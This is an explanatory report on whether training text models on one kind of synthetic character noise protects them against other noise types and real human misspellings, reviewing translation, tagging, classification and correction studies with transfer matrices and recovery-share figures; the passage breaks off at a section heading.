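# Does training on one kind of character noise protect text models against other kinds and against real misspellings?

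## Character noise, human misspellings and how transfer is measured

Character noise is any change to the letters in a text that still lets a reader recover the intended words. In "The whle dives", for example, most English readers easily supply the missing letter. Translation systems, text classifiers and chatbots learn largely from text with few spelling errors, and they tend to do worse when the input has many. One remedy is noise training, which adds artificial errors to the training text while still requiring the model to produce the right answer. These errors are very easy to generate, but human misspellings are harder to collect. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that human misspellings also vary with who is writing and when, so nobody can be sure of collecting the right ones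 in advance.

The program makes only a few kinds of error, and users make others. Transfer is an improvement over a model trained on clean text, measured on an error type that was absent from training. Published answers conflict on how much transfer to expect.

### What one wrong letter does to a model

Most current language models receive text as subword tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training that represents the token.

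Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted a compression method called byte pair encoding to build such vocabularies. It starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Common words end up as one symbol and rare words stay in pieces. The vocabulary can therefore spell any word, which was the purpose of the method. For example, after learning a toy vocabulary from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the procedure splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

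A tokenizer treats a misspelling like any other rare word and usually splits it into fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizers of GPT-4o (from OpenAI), Llama-3.2 (from Meta) and mBERT (an older multilingual model from Google) all have "doctor" as a single token. For "doctro", GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "doct" and "ro", Llama's gives "do", "ct" and "ro", and mBERT's gives "doc" and "tro". The model therefore receives vectors for these fragments, learned from other words that contain them, instead of the vector for "doctor". It may still recover the meaning from the fragments and the rest of the sentence, but only if its training gave it practice at doing so. Common misspellings can be exceptions, since a tokenizer built on web text full of "teh" may well have a token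 for it.

A character CNN (convolutional neural network) builds a word's representation from short runs of its letters instead. In the design of Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, every letter has a small vector. The network lines up the vectors of a word's letters, adds a marker at each end of the word, and slides a set of filters along the row. A filter of width *w* covers *w* neighbouring characters at a time, and its value at position *i* is

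f[i] = tanh(⟨C[i : i+w−1], H⟩ + b)

where C holds the letter vectors, H is the filter and b is a constant. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is large when the letters under the filter resemble the run that the filter has learned to pick out, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. For each filter the network keeps the largest value anywhere in the word and discards the position. Several hundred filters give several hundred numbers, and that list is what the rest of the model gets as the word.

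With ^ and $ as the end markers and filters of width three, "doctor" contains the runs ^do, doc, oct, cto, tor and or$. Swapping the last two letters to make "doctro" keeps the first three runs and replaces the others with ctr, tro and ro$. A filter that responded strongly to "tor" now takes its value from its next best match, so its output falls, while a filter for "tro" may respond more strongly than before. With filters of width six, which Belinkov and Bisk (2017) chose for their translation model in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, no run survives intact. The damage is still more graded than with subword tokens, since a run with four of its six characters in place can match in part.

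### The edit types

Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate four edits on the word "whale". The table includes their examples and adds scrambled letters and neighbouring-key typos, which other experiments use.

| Edit type | What the program does | "whale" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | removes one letter | whle |
| Insertion | adds a random letter at a random place | wxhale |
| Substitution | puts a random letter in place of another | whalz |
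| Swap | exchanges two adjacent letters | wahle |
| Scramble, inner | shuffles all letters except the first and last | wlahe |
| Scramble, full | shuffles all letters | hlewa |
| Neighbouring key | replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard | whake |

Papers use different names for the same kind of noise. A substitution is a "flip" in Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, and a swap is often called a "transposition". One name can also cover different procedures. Belinkov and Bisk make one swap per word and never move the first or last letter, so words of fewer than four letters stay unchanged. Heigold and colleagues go through each word from left to right and swap at each position with a probability of 10%, so a letter can move several places and a long word can change twice.

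Swaps and scrambles change only the order of a word's letters, while substitutions replace a letter and leave the others in place. Deletions and insertions change the length of the word and the distances between its letters, which Karpukhin and colleagues single out as a different kind of challenge for a character CNN. The edits also differ in how many wrong forms they can produce. "Whale" has five possible deletions and four possible swaps, but 125 possible substitutions using only the 26 letters, so a model is much less likely to see any particular substitution in training.

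A program can also add noise that readers can't undo. In one example from Heigold and colleagues, swaps turn a price of $10.74 into $1.074, which no reader could correct without knowing the price. A fully scrambled long word is nearly as hard to recover. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, include full scrambles in their catalogue of edits "for completeness", without assuming that people read them well.

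The noise rate is the share of either words or characters that the program alters, and these two measures are easy to confuse. For words averaging six letters, Heigold and colleagues estimate that altering 10% of characters produces about one typo in every two words, altering 20% produces one per word, and altering 30% produces two per word.

### How people misspell

Writers sometimes mistype words they know how to spell. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, link four kinds of edit to typing movements. A replacement happens when a finger hits a neighbouring key, an insertion when it hits two keys at once, and a deletion when it fails to press a key. A swap happens when the two hands get out of step, so their typo generator swaps only letters typed by different hands. For example, it can turn "doctor"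 into "doctro", because on an English keyboard the right hand types the *o* and the left hand types the *r*. A word's chance of getting a typo is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get one as a four-letter word. The generator does not change numbers.

Other misspellings are errors of spelling knowledge, which occur when the writer does not know the standard form or has it wrong. Kukich (1992), in *Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, gives "recieve" as an example and treats phonetic errors, such as "abiss" for "abyss" or "nacherly" for "naturally", as a special class in which the writer spells the sound. Belinkov and Bisk show German cases, including "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", where *tz* and *z* sound the same, and "Naturlich" for "Natürlich", which lacks the diacritic. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) explain in their survey,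 *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that linguists sometimes use "error" for lack of knowledge and "mistake" for fatigue or carelessness. It is often impossible to tell which one occurred from the text alone. For example, "recieve" could result from a false belief about English or from accidentally swapping *i* and *e*.

By one measure, human misspellings are close to random edits. Kukich reports a 1964 finding by Damerau that about 80% of misspelled words contained exactly one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap. The share depends on the material, and a later count in handwritten essays found several edits in 31% of misspellings. Even when people make the same kind of edit as a random program, they don't choose letters at random. A German speller who writes "trozdem" for "trotzdem" leaves out the second *t* because it makes no difference to the sound, while a program that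 deletes at random is equally likely to remove any of the word's eight letters. A missing diacritic is a substitution that a random program would almost never make.

### Injected misspellings and authentic text

Testing a translation system on misspelled text requires misspelled sentences with correct translations, which Belinkov and Bisk did not have. They took misspellings from records of corrections, using Wikipedia edit histories for French and German and essays by language learners for German and Czech, and made a look-up table from each correct word to its recorded misspellings. A program then went through clean test sentences and replaced each word that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. These are injected misspellings, meaning human errors inserted by a program.

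Belinkov and Bisk call this noise "natural". Sperduti and Moreo call it "hybrid" and keep "natural" for misspellings in text as its writers left it, which this report calls authentic text. Injection has the advantage that the same sentence exists in a clean and a noisy version, so any difference in score is due to the spelling. The distinction still matters because injection produces text that nobody would write. At the highest setting, every word with an entry is misspelled, which in the tests of Karpukhin and colleagues means between a fifth and a half of all words, and words without an entry are always correct. Injection also loses the writer's habits, because the program picks each error separately, whereas someone who drops diacritics drops them everywhere.

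### Noise training, step by step

Suppose an English-to-French translation model's training data pair "The whale dives" with "La baleine plonge". A program picks words at the chosen noise rate, here "whale", and applies an edit, such as a deletion, which gives "The whle dives". The model then trains as usual on the misspelled sentence and the original translation. Because only the input is noisy, the model isn't trained to reproduce the error. A classifier's training data are altered in the same way, and the category stays the same.

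Studies add noise to training data in different ways. Karpukhin and colleagues leave each word unchanged with a probability of 60% and apply each of the four main edits with a probability of 10%. They draw new errors on every pass through the data, so the model sees many noisy versions of the same sentence. Belinkov and Bisk prepare one fixed noisy copy of the training set for each kind of noise, and when they mix kinds, they choose one per sentence. A model that sees "whale" misspelled a dozen times, always as "whle", gets less varied training than one that sees a dozen different misspellings, even if the noise rate is the same.

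### Measuring transfer

Many of the experiments score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one, and penalizes translations that are too short. Post (2018) warns in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because they also depend on settings such as how the software splits the human translation into words.

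A transfer matrix lists model scores, with a row for each type of noise used in training and a column for each type used in testing. The numbers below are invented.

| Training text | Clean test | Swaps | Deletions | Injected misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Swaps | 39 | 37 | 25 | 28 |
| Deletions | 39 | 30 | 36 | 23 |

A test is matched when its noise is the same kind used in training. The matched scores here are 37 for swaps and 36 for deletions. Matched scores usually look good, but they don't measure transfer. Mismatched scores do, when each is compared with the top row of its column. Transfer need not be symmetric. Training on deletions raises the score on swaps from 20 to 30, while training on swaps raises the score on deletions only from 22 to 25. Either kind of training lowers the score on clean text by one point.

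Gains in points are hard to compare when the losses differ, and the recovery share deals with this by asking what part of the loss noise training regains:

recovery share = (noise-trained score on noisy text − clean-trained score on noisy text) ÷ (clean-trained score on clean text − clean-trained score on noisy text)

The clean-trained model's score falls from 40 to 24 on injected misspellings, a loss of 16 points. The swap-trained model scores 28, regaining 4 of those 16 points, for a recovery share of 25%. The deletion-trained model scores 23, which is worse than no noise training, so its recovery share is about −6%.

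Recovery share is unreliable when misspellings lower the clean-trained model's score only slightly. If the drop is one point, a chance fluctuation of half a point becomes a recovery share of 50%. The measure also leaves out any drop in the score on clean text caused by training on noise. Some papers use a different denominator. Eger and Benz divide the gain by the clean score, so the swap-trained model's 4-point gain would count as 10 percentage points. A reader who mistook that for a recovery share would think the training much less effective than it was.

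Eger and Benz also use leave-one-out training, in which a model is trained on every edit type in a catalogue except the one used in the test. This is closer to what a careful developer would do, since a developer who can generate ten kinds of noise would not train on just one. The difficulty of the test depends on the catalogue. Theirs contains both inner and full scrambles, so a model trained without inner scrambles is still trained on full ones, some of which leave the first and last letters in place, as inner scrambles do.

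### Three steps of rising difficulty

The easiest test of transfer uses only synthetic noise, checking whether training on character swaps helps a model handle deletions or neighbouring-key errors. The experimenter controls all the conditions, and a failure is informative because a model that cannot transfer from one kind of random edit to another is unlikely to transfer to real misspellings.

Injected misspellings are harder because they follow sound, habit and keyboard layout, and some contain several edits at once. But the surrounding sentence is still clean and has a correct translation or label, so the recovery share is easy to compute.

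Authentic text usually has no clean version to compare it with, so unless somebody corrects it by hand, nobody can tell how much of a poor score the misspellings caused. It also departs from standard writing in ways that have little to do with misspelling, such as slang, new names, emoticons and loose grammar. Karpukhin and colleagues mention French Reddit users who write "catho" for "catholique". These users deliberately drop five letters in a row, which a program that makes one random edit per word will never do.

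## Training on one edit type and testing on another

Most controlled tests of transfer between synthetic edit types date from 2017 to 2021. They cover small networks trained from scratch on a single task, and BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models that take subword tokens as input and are fine-tuned for tasks such as tagging and classification. They don't cover today's large generative models, so their results are best treated as historical. Two experiments from 2026 add a little to this evidence.

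### Swaps, scrambles and substitutions in a tagger

Heigold and colleagues first studied morphological tagging, in which a model labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number and tense. Their main tagger used an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, to turn each word's letters into a vector. Another LSTM then processed these vectors across the sentence in both directions. They trained the tagger on five versions of the same English text: clean, with every word inner-scrambled, with 10% swaps, with 10% substitutions, and with sentences that cycled through clean, scrambled, swapped and substituted.

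The clean-trained tagger's accuracy fell from about 95% on clean text to about 80% on each kind of noise. (These figures are approximate because the results are in a bar chart.) Training on the same kind of noise as the test brought accuracy back above 90% in every case. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambles by about ten points, roughly two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the noise. The swap-trained tagger did slightly worse than the clean-trained one on substitutions, although training on substitutions did help with swaps and scrambles.

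The gain on scrambles from training on swaps is only limited evidence of transfer, because the two kinds of noise overlap. In a four-letter word, the only inner scramble that changes anything is a swap of the two middle letters. The loss on substitutions better indicates what happens when the test noise is new. The rotation included all three kinds of noise, so none was new at test time, and the tagger trained on it did fairly well on all three and on clean text.

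Heigold and colleagues also tested the effect of noise rate in German, where the tagger chooses among 681 combinations of features, compared with 119 in English. They trained separate taggers with substitutions in 10%, 20% and 30% of characters and varied the rate in the test as well. The training rate made little difference, and all three taggers handled clean text almost as well as one trained on clean text. They conclude that a mismatch of type can do more harm than a mismatch of rate. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because their printed results on type are for English, while those on rate are for substitutions in German.

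Replacing the letter-reading LSTM with a character CNN gave similar results. A conditional random field, an older statistical method that uses whole words, prefixes and suffixes, showed the same pattern, but its accuracy under noise was 5 to 10 points lower. The unit of text mattered more than the architecture. A tagger that read subword tokens from a small vocabulary of 2,000 lost more accuracy on mismatched noise than one that read letters.

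The same paper's German-to-English translation experiment did not test models on noise types missing from their training data. Heigold and colleagues trained on one mixture, in which half the sentences were clean and the rest contained swaps, substitutions or scrambles, and then tested on each type separately. The experiment still shows how much a model regains when its training includes the noise it is tested on. On scrambles, the letter-based system's BLEU score rose from 5.4 to 20.0, against 30.7 on clean text, a recovery share of 58%. With subword tokens, the score rose only from 3.6 to 9.4, against 31.6 on clean text, a share of 21%. For swaps, the shares were 74% with letters and 44% with subword tokens. A subword model can therefore do badly even on noise that was in its training data, so attributing a low score on unseen noise to failed transfer requires comparing it with the score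 of a model trained on that noise.

### A word recogniser and eight kinds of noise

*Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUDE, a recogniser that takes a misspelled sentence and outputs the correct word at each position. It can correct spelling directly or clean up text before another system processes it. The paper used scrambles (which it calls permutations), deletions, insertions and substitutions, each in an inner version that leaves the first and last letters unchanged and a full version that can change any letter. These eight kinds of noise give an eight-by-eight matrix of training noise against test noise.

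In both training and testing, every word of more than three letters got an error, and shorter words got none. The table below shows the percentage of words that MUDE recognised for the inner version of each edit type. The last row is for a recogniser trained on the full versions of all four types together.

| Training noise | Scrambles | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
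| Scrambles | 98.81 | 82.55 | 92.21 | 71.39 |
| Deletions | 90.83 | 95.86 | 79.96 | 81.99 |
| Insertions | 94.79 | 77.30 | 97.16 | 82.86 |
| Substitutions | 91.71 | 88.34 | 81.19 | 90.52 |
| All types | 96.45 | 94.26 | 95.30 | 91.51 |

A model trained on scrambled words scored 71.39% on substitutions, compared with 90.52% for one trained on substitutions. The score seems to count every word, including short words the noise leaves intact. If so, accuracy on the misspelled words alone must be lower than these figures.

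The matrix has no row for a recogniser trained on clean text, but the scramble row can serve as the baseline for judging whether the other scores show transfer. The part of MUDE that encodes a word's letters ignores their order, so "whale" and "wlahe" give it identical input, and training on scrambles amounts to training on clean words. The results support this, since every recogniser trained on deletions, insertions or substitutions was exactly as accurate on inner scrambles as on full ones.

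Relative to the scramble row, training on one edit type gave some protection against others. Insertion training raised accuracy on substitutions by 11 points, and deletion training raised it by nearly as much. Both gains were more than half of the 19 points gained by training on substitutions. This makes sense for a model that ignores letter order, because a substitution leaves it with one letter missing and one extra. Substitution training also raised accuracy on deletions by 6 points.

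Other combinations hurt accuracy. Deletion training lowered it by 12 points on insertions, and insertion training lowered it by 5 points on deletions. Some of this loss probably has little to do with edit types and comes instead from training with an error in every long word, which leaves no intact long words to learn from. The scramble column is in effect a test on clean words, and there the other three single-type recognisers score 4 to 8 points below the baseline. Noise training normally leaves many words unchanged, so these losses likely overstate the risk.

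Substitution training scored 91.71% on scrambles, but this is not evidence of transfer, because clean training would have scored about 98.8% there. Scramble training scored only 71.39% on substitutions, but the gap between 91.71% and 71.39% therefore doesn't show that transfer is stronger from substitutions to scrambles than the other way around.

Wang and colleagues conclude that MUDE generalizes well only between similar kinds of noise, and the average scores support this. Over all eight tests, including the matched ones, the recognisers trained on a single edit type averaged between 83.65% and 87.91%. The scramble-trained recogniser, which stands in for clean training, averaged 85.70%. Training on one arbitrary edit type therefore worked about as well, on average, as training without noise. Training on all the types raised the average to 94.13%, and on substitutions it scored a percentage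 point higher than matched training.

### RoBERTa and the Zéroe catalogue

Eger and Benz ran the largest of these matrices, on RoBERTa. Their catalogue, Zéroe, includes scrambles, keyboard typos, and several kinds of noise that people use to disguise words online: removing the vowels, inserting symbols ("h}ar}m}less"), cutting off the last letter, running words together, and replacing letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets. It also includes human misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and phonetic respellings made by a program.

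They fine-tuned RoBERTa for part-of-speech tagging, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and toxicity detection (labelling abusive comments). Test noise affected 20%, 50% or 80% of words, and the training data for each noise-trained model mixed all three rates. The table gives the average gain over a model trained on clean text, in percentage points.

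| Training noise | Tagging | Inference | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| Every type except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other type | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on every edit type except the tested one produced a quarter of the gain from training on the tested type in tagging, and half of it in inference. Training on a single different type produced very little of that gain in either task. Part of the stronger result for toxicity, roughly 3 to 5 points, reflects a better classifier in general, because every kind of noise training also raised the score on clean comments, from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Tagging and inference are better guides to transfer because noise training usually lowered their clean scores slightly.

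Eger and Benz use the tagging results to sort their edit types into three clusters. Within a cluster, training on one type tends to protect against another. The largest cluster contains the types that remove, replace or add characters: vowel removal, truncation, keyboard typos, inserted symbols, look-alike letters and human misspellings. Look-alike letters fit this cluster poorly, because nearly every kind of training helped against them. The second cluster contains inner and full scrambles, since both destroy the order of letters. The third contains only phonetic respelling, which rewrites whole words. The tagging experiment did not include running words together.

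The clusters are only a rough guide. In tagging, full-scramble training raised accuracy on inner scrambles by 2 to 4 points, but inner-scramble training had no measurable effect on accuracy on full scrambles. In inference, full-scramble training helped much more, raising accuracy on inner scrambles from 51.6% to 78.1% at the highest noise rate. The leave-one-out model, trained on nine kinds of noise including full scrambles, reached 68.5%. A developer who correctly guesses which noise is related to the kind the model will face can therefore do better by training on that noise alone than on a broad mixture. In tagging, however, the mixture did slightly better, at 73.7% against 71.7%.

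About two in five of the mismatched cells for tagging are negative, meaning that the model did worse with noise training than with clean training. Full-scramble training caused the largest losses, including a drop of nearly 8 points on words with inserted symbols. All 24 of the mismatched cells for phonetic respelling are also negative, but by only 1 to 2 points. Eger and Benz note that their phonetic program left many words unchanged, so these cells mostly reflect the small loss that noise training causes on clean text.

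Two problems limit the conclusions that the averages support. First, the catalogue's types of noise differ greatly in strength at the same nominal rate. Truncation removes one letter from a word, for example, while the keyboard program can replace most of them. Eger and Benz found that the loss of performance follows the number of altered characters fairly closely, so a weak result for one type may reflect heavier noise rather than less familiar noise. Second, one of the largest apparent gains looks like a mistake. Training on human misspellings seems to add 29.6 points on inserted symbols at the highest rate, after only 6.7 at the middle rate. The accuracy printed for that result, 47.71%, is also the same model's score on keyboard typos in the table.

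### Keyboard typos against human misspellings

Because Zéroe's test types include injected human misspellings, the matrix also shows how each kind of artificial noise prepares RoBERTa for them. Keyboard typos are the natural candidate, and they were in fact the best single choice in both tagging and inference. These are the accuracies with 80% of words affected, in per cent:

| Training text | Tagging | Inference |
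|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.06 | 56.31 |
| Keyboard typos | 54.26 | 69.52 |
| Every type except human misspellings | 56.78 | 67.40 |
| Human misspellings | 66.76 | 84.06 |

Models trained on clean text scored 96.65% in tagging and 90.41% in inference when tested on clean text. In tagging, keyboard training raised accuracy on noisy text by 4.2 points and matched training raised it by 16.7. Keyboard training thus recovered 9% of the accuracy lost to noise, compared with 14% for leave-one-out training and 36% for matched training. In inference, keyboard training recovered 39%, leave-one-out training 33% and matched training 81%.

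The same noise transferred four times as well in one task as in the other. This may be partly because a tagger has to label every word, including the misspelled ones, whereas an inference model can often compare two sentences using the words it still recognises. The training sets also differ in size, at 13,000 examples for tagging and 550,000 for inference. Either difference could explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

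The matched scores may also be inflated. If the training and test misspellings came from the same list, as seems likely, the model could memorize specific misspellings, which would not help with those outside the list. Training on keyboard typos would then be more useful than its share of the matched gain suggests.

In tagging, training on either inner or full scrambles lowered accuracy on human misspellings at every noise rate. This is unsurprising, since people rarely misspell words by scrambling them, as in "hlewa" for "whale". Belinkov and Bisk's translation matrix also includes scrambles among its training types and has a column for human misspellings.

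### Correctors that meet the wrong errors

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and run the text through a corrector first. The corrector then has to handle unseen errors, and its task is harder than a tagger's because it must restore the right letters without changing correct words.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained a recogniser on added, dropped and swapped letters and keyboard typos. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested it on the ten kinds of noise in Zéroe. They applied each kind to 400 sentences at a rate of 30% and used a BERT-based similarity score to measure how close the corrected sentences were in meaning to the originals. The recogniser scored 0.26 on look-alike letters, 0.28 on full scrambles, 0.30 on phonetic respellings and 0.38 on missing vowels, where higher is better. An ordinary spellchecker that used a dictionary and word frequencies,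 but was not trained on noise, did better on eight of the ten kinds.

The recogniser failed, but its scores only partly fit Keller and colleagues' explanation that it could not generalize from simple typos to a wider range of errors. It scored just 0.416 on keyboard typos, which were in its training, slightly below its 0.423 on human misspellings. Its best score, 0.520, was on inner scrambles, although swaps were the only reordering in its training. According to Wang and colleagues, this design represents a word as a bag of characters, so changing their order has little effect. The recogniser also introduced more mistakes into clean sentences than the spellchecker did. With these weaknesses, it would have done badly on Zéroe even if its training had included every error type in the benchmark.

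Keller and colleagues' own corrector is not trained on errors. It lists dictionary words within a few edits of each misspelled word, then uses BERT to choose the one that fits the sentence. It scored 0.832 on keyboard typos and 0.764 on human misspellings. This offers an alternative to relying on transfer, but it is slow, taking about eight seconds per sentence compared with a tenth of a second for the recogniser.

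*Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which only the training noise changed between runs. OCR software, which reads text from scanned pages, often confuses letters that look alike in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, both of which occur in Uzbek texts. The experiment trained a corrector based on ByT5, a model that reads single bytes instead of subword tokens. Training on look-alike letters reduced the character errors in a reference set of OCR text by 15.1%, while training on random noise increased them by 7.1%. On a synthetic test, look-alike training reduced errors by 24.0% and random-noise training increased them by 75.1%.

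Training on the wrong noise can therefore make a corrector add more errors than it fixes, even with byte-level input, which should make letters easier to handle. This is probably because a corrector trained on random errors changes letters that were right. The same mismatch hurts a classifier less, because a classifier doesn't have to reproduce the text. Scanner errors also have their own pattern, so the result isn't direct evidence about misspellings.

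### Dialogue systems and spam filters

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested transfer between kinds of noise in a BERT model for task-oriented chatbots. The model identified what a user wanted, such as booking a flight, and marked the words that gave the details, such as the city. The researchers trained it on one of seven kinds of noise at a time and tested it on all seven. Most of the seven, including synonyms, paraphrases and punctuation, are not character noise, but abbreviations, capital letters and misspellings are closely related to this report's question.

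In the test, 15% of words were human misspellings from public lists. These hardly affected the model's judgement of what the user wanted, but they lowered its F1 score for marking details in air travel queries from 95.6 to 86.5. F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly marked details and has a maximum of 100. Training on abbreviations, which a program made partly by dropping vowels, raised the score to 90.0, recovering 38% of the loss. Training on synthetic misspellings raised it to 94.6, recovering 89%. The program that made these misspellings took its error probabilities from real data, so the 89% is not evidence of how well training on random edits would work. On a second set of queries, for a general voice assistant, training on abbreviations recovered 29% of the loss and training on synthetic misspellings recovered 73%.

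Sengupta and colleagues say that training on abbreviations helps because the model becomes more familiar with fragments of words. This fits well with another of their results. When they sometimes split words into unusual fragments during training, without adding any spelling errors, the score on misspelled air-travel queries rose to 92.7, higher than with abbreviations. On voice-assistant queries, the same method raised the score on misspelled text by only one point and lowered the score on clean text by three.

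They also describe capital letters as unrelated to the other kinds of noise, but their results on air-travel queries contradict this. BERT's tokenizer breaks a word in capitals into small pieces, and the model trained on clean text scored only 22.7 on these queries when they were written in capitals. Training on misspellings raised the score to 50.1, and training on abbreviations raised it to 36.2. On voice-assistant queries in capitals, however, training on abbreviations lowered the score from 5.0 to 3.0.

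In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT filter on spam messages with inserted letters and invisible characters, then tested it on seven other kinds of change. On the five that visibly altered words, such as deletions, swaps and added spaces, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on every type. When Latin letters were replaced with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, it caught 79.7% of the spam, compared with 41.3% for a filter trained on unaltered messages and 99.5% for the one trained on every type. Salman and colleagues conclude that training on one kind of change protects against others in the same family, but less well against those outside it.

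The agreement within the family is less informative than it seems, because the clean-trained filter already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with visible changes. The gain on deletions, from 95.2% to 98.5%, is only about ten of the 300 test messages. The large gain on look-alike letters is less likely to be due to chance, but Salman and colleagues altered only spam, both in training and in the test. The filter could have improved by learning that strange characters are a sign of spam, without getting any better at recognizing the words that contain them. Testing it on legitimate messages with the same alterations would show which of the two it had learned.

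## Two translation studies that disagree about human misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk trained translation models on artificial noise and found that almost none of the benefit carried over to human misspellings. Two years later, Karpukhin and colleagues ran a very similar experiment in which noise training regained up to half of the performance lost to human misspellings. Both groups translated TED talks into English from German, French and Czech, used a character CNN to read the source words, and took their misspellings from largely the same records of corrections.

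The training sets are small for machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk count between 122,000 and 235,000 sentence pairs per language. *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) raises this as a limitation of Karpukhin and colleagues' results, and it applies equally to Belinkov and Bisk's earlier results.

### The misspelling lists

Belinkov and Bisk's look-up tables differ greatly in size between the languages, but each covers a large part of the test text.

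| | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with at least one recorded misspelling | 65,156 | 1,344 | 6,036 |
| Average misspellings per listed word | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Share of test words that have an entry | 41% | 40% | 51% |

The list covers only 1,344 German words, but they account for 40% of the running text, so they must include many of the language's most common words, most of which are short. Among words of more than four letters, the share with an entry falls to 25% in German and 32% in Czech. The German test therefore measures how well a model handles about 3,400 misspellings of fairly ordinary words, many of which appear repeatedly.

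### Belinkov and Bisk's transfer matrix

Their main model passes the output of the character CNN through two LSTM layers and produces the English translation one word at a time. They trained it on swaps, inner scrambles, full scrambles, neighbouring-key typos or human misspellings, and on some mixtures of these. In both training and testing, the noise altered every word that the chosen edit could change or, for human misspellings, every word that had an entry in the misspelling list.

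These are the BLEU scores for German, leaving out inner scrambles:

| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Full scrambles | Keyboard typos | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full scrambles | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Misspellings | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
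| Full scrambles and keyboard typos | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Full scrambles, keyboard typos and misspellings | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

A model tested on the noise it was trained on did almost as well as the clean-trained model did on clean text. Among the types of noise that reorder letters, transfer was strong from full scrambles to swaps (a score of 33.44) but not from swaps to full scrambles (2.19). The swap-trained model scored 29.03 on inner scrambles, which keep the first and last letters in place, so it fails when those letters move too. French and Czech show the same pattern.

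Training did not transfer usefully between reordering and keyboard typos. Training on full scrambles lowered the score on keyboard typos from 6.40 to 3.00, and training on keyboard typos raised the score on swaps by less than one point.

On human misspellings in German, the clean-trained model scored 14.02. Full-scramble training raised this to 14.47, keyboard training lowered it to 13.88, and training on a mixture of the two raised it to 15.59. Across three languages, Belinkov and Bisk trained fifteen models on artificial noise alone, including the mixtures of scrambles and typos. Ten of them, including all five in Czech, did worse on misspellings than the clean-trained model for the same language. The German mixture's gain of 1.57 points was the largest of the fifteen.

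Training on human misspellings protected just as poorly against artificial noise. The German model trained on them scored 4.80 on keyboard typos and 8.20 on swaps, lower than the model trained on clean text, which scored 6.40 and 9.25.

Training on misspellings raised the score on misspelled text to 34.59, but the training and test misspellings came from the same list, which inflates this figure. The score on clean text fell by 9 points in German, nearly 14 in French and 8 in Czech, and in each language the model translated misspelled text better than correct text. This is probably because the program replaced every listed word throughout the training set, so the correct spellings of some very common words never appeared in it.

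Mixing the kinds of noise avoided most of this damage. The model trained on full scrambles, keyboard typos and misspellings scored between 29.81 and 31.60 on every German test set, though it lost 3.5 points on clean text. It had the best average of any model in all three languages, although it was not the best on any single kind of noise. But the mixture contained every kind of noise in the test or a similar kind, so these scores are not evidence of transfer. When Belinkov and Bisk left keyboard typos out of the mixture, the score on those typos fell back to 4.77.

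They concluded that good artificial errors will probably need explicit knowledge of sounds and grammar.

### Two other remedies in the same paper

Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so scrambling the letters doesn't affect it. Misspellings still lowered its scores. Trained on clean German text, it scored 27.53 on clean text and 9.41 on misspellings. Training on a mixture of scrambles and keyboard typos raised the misspelling score only to 11.07. Scrambled and clean text are identical inputs to this model, so the mixture amounted to half clean text and half keyboard typos. Training on keyboard typos alone lowered the clean score to 10.04. Because training was this unstable, the letter-averaging results are weak evidence about transfer in either direction.

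A spellchecker did better than noise training in German and French. Belinkov and Bisk ran the misspelled German text through Google Translate, which scored 18.6, compared with 38.7 on clean text. When, before translating, they accepted the top suggestion of Google's spellchecker for every error it found, the score rose to 25.0, a recovery share of 32%. The share was 18% in French. In Czech the spellchecker made the translation slightly worse, because it often offered a long list of possible word forms and the first was frequently wrong. These shares are only loosely comparable with those for noise training, because Google's system was a different and stronger translator. But they suggest that a good part of the damage in German was repairable.

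### Karpukhin and colleagues' four random edits

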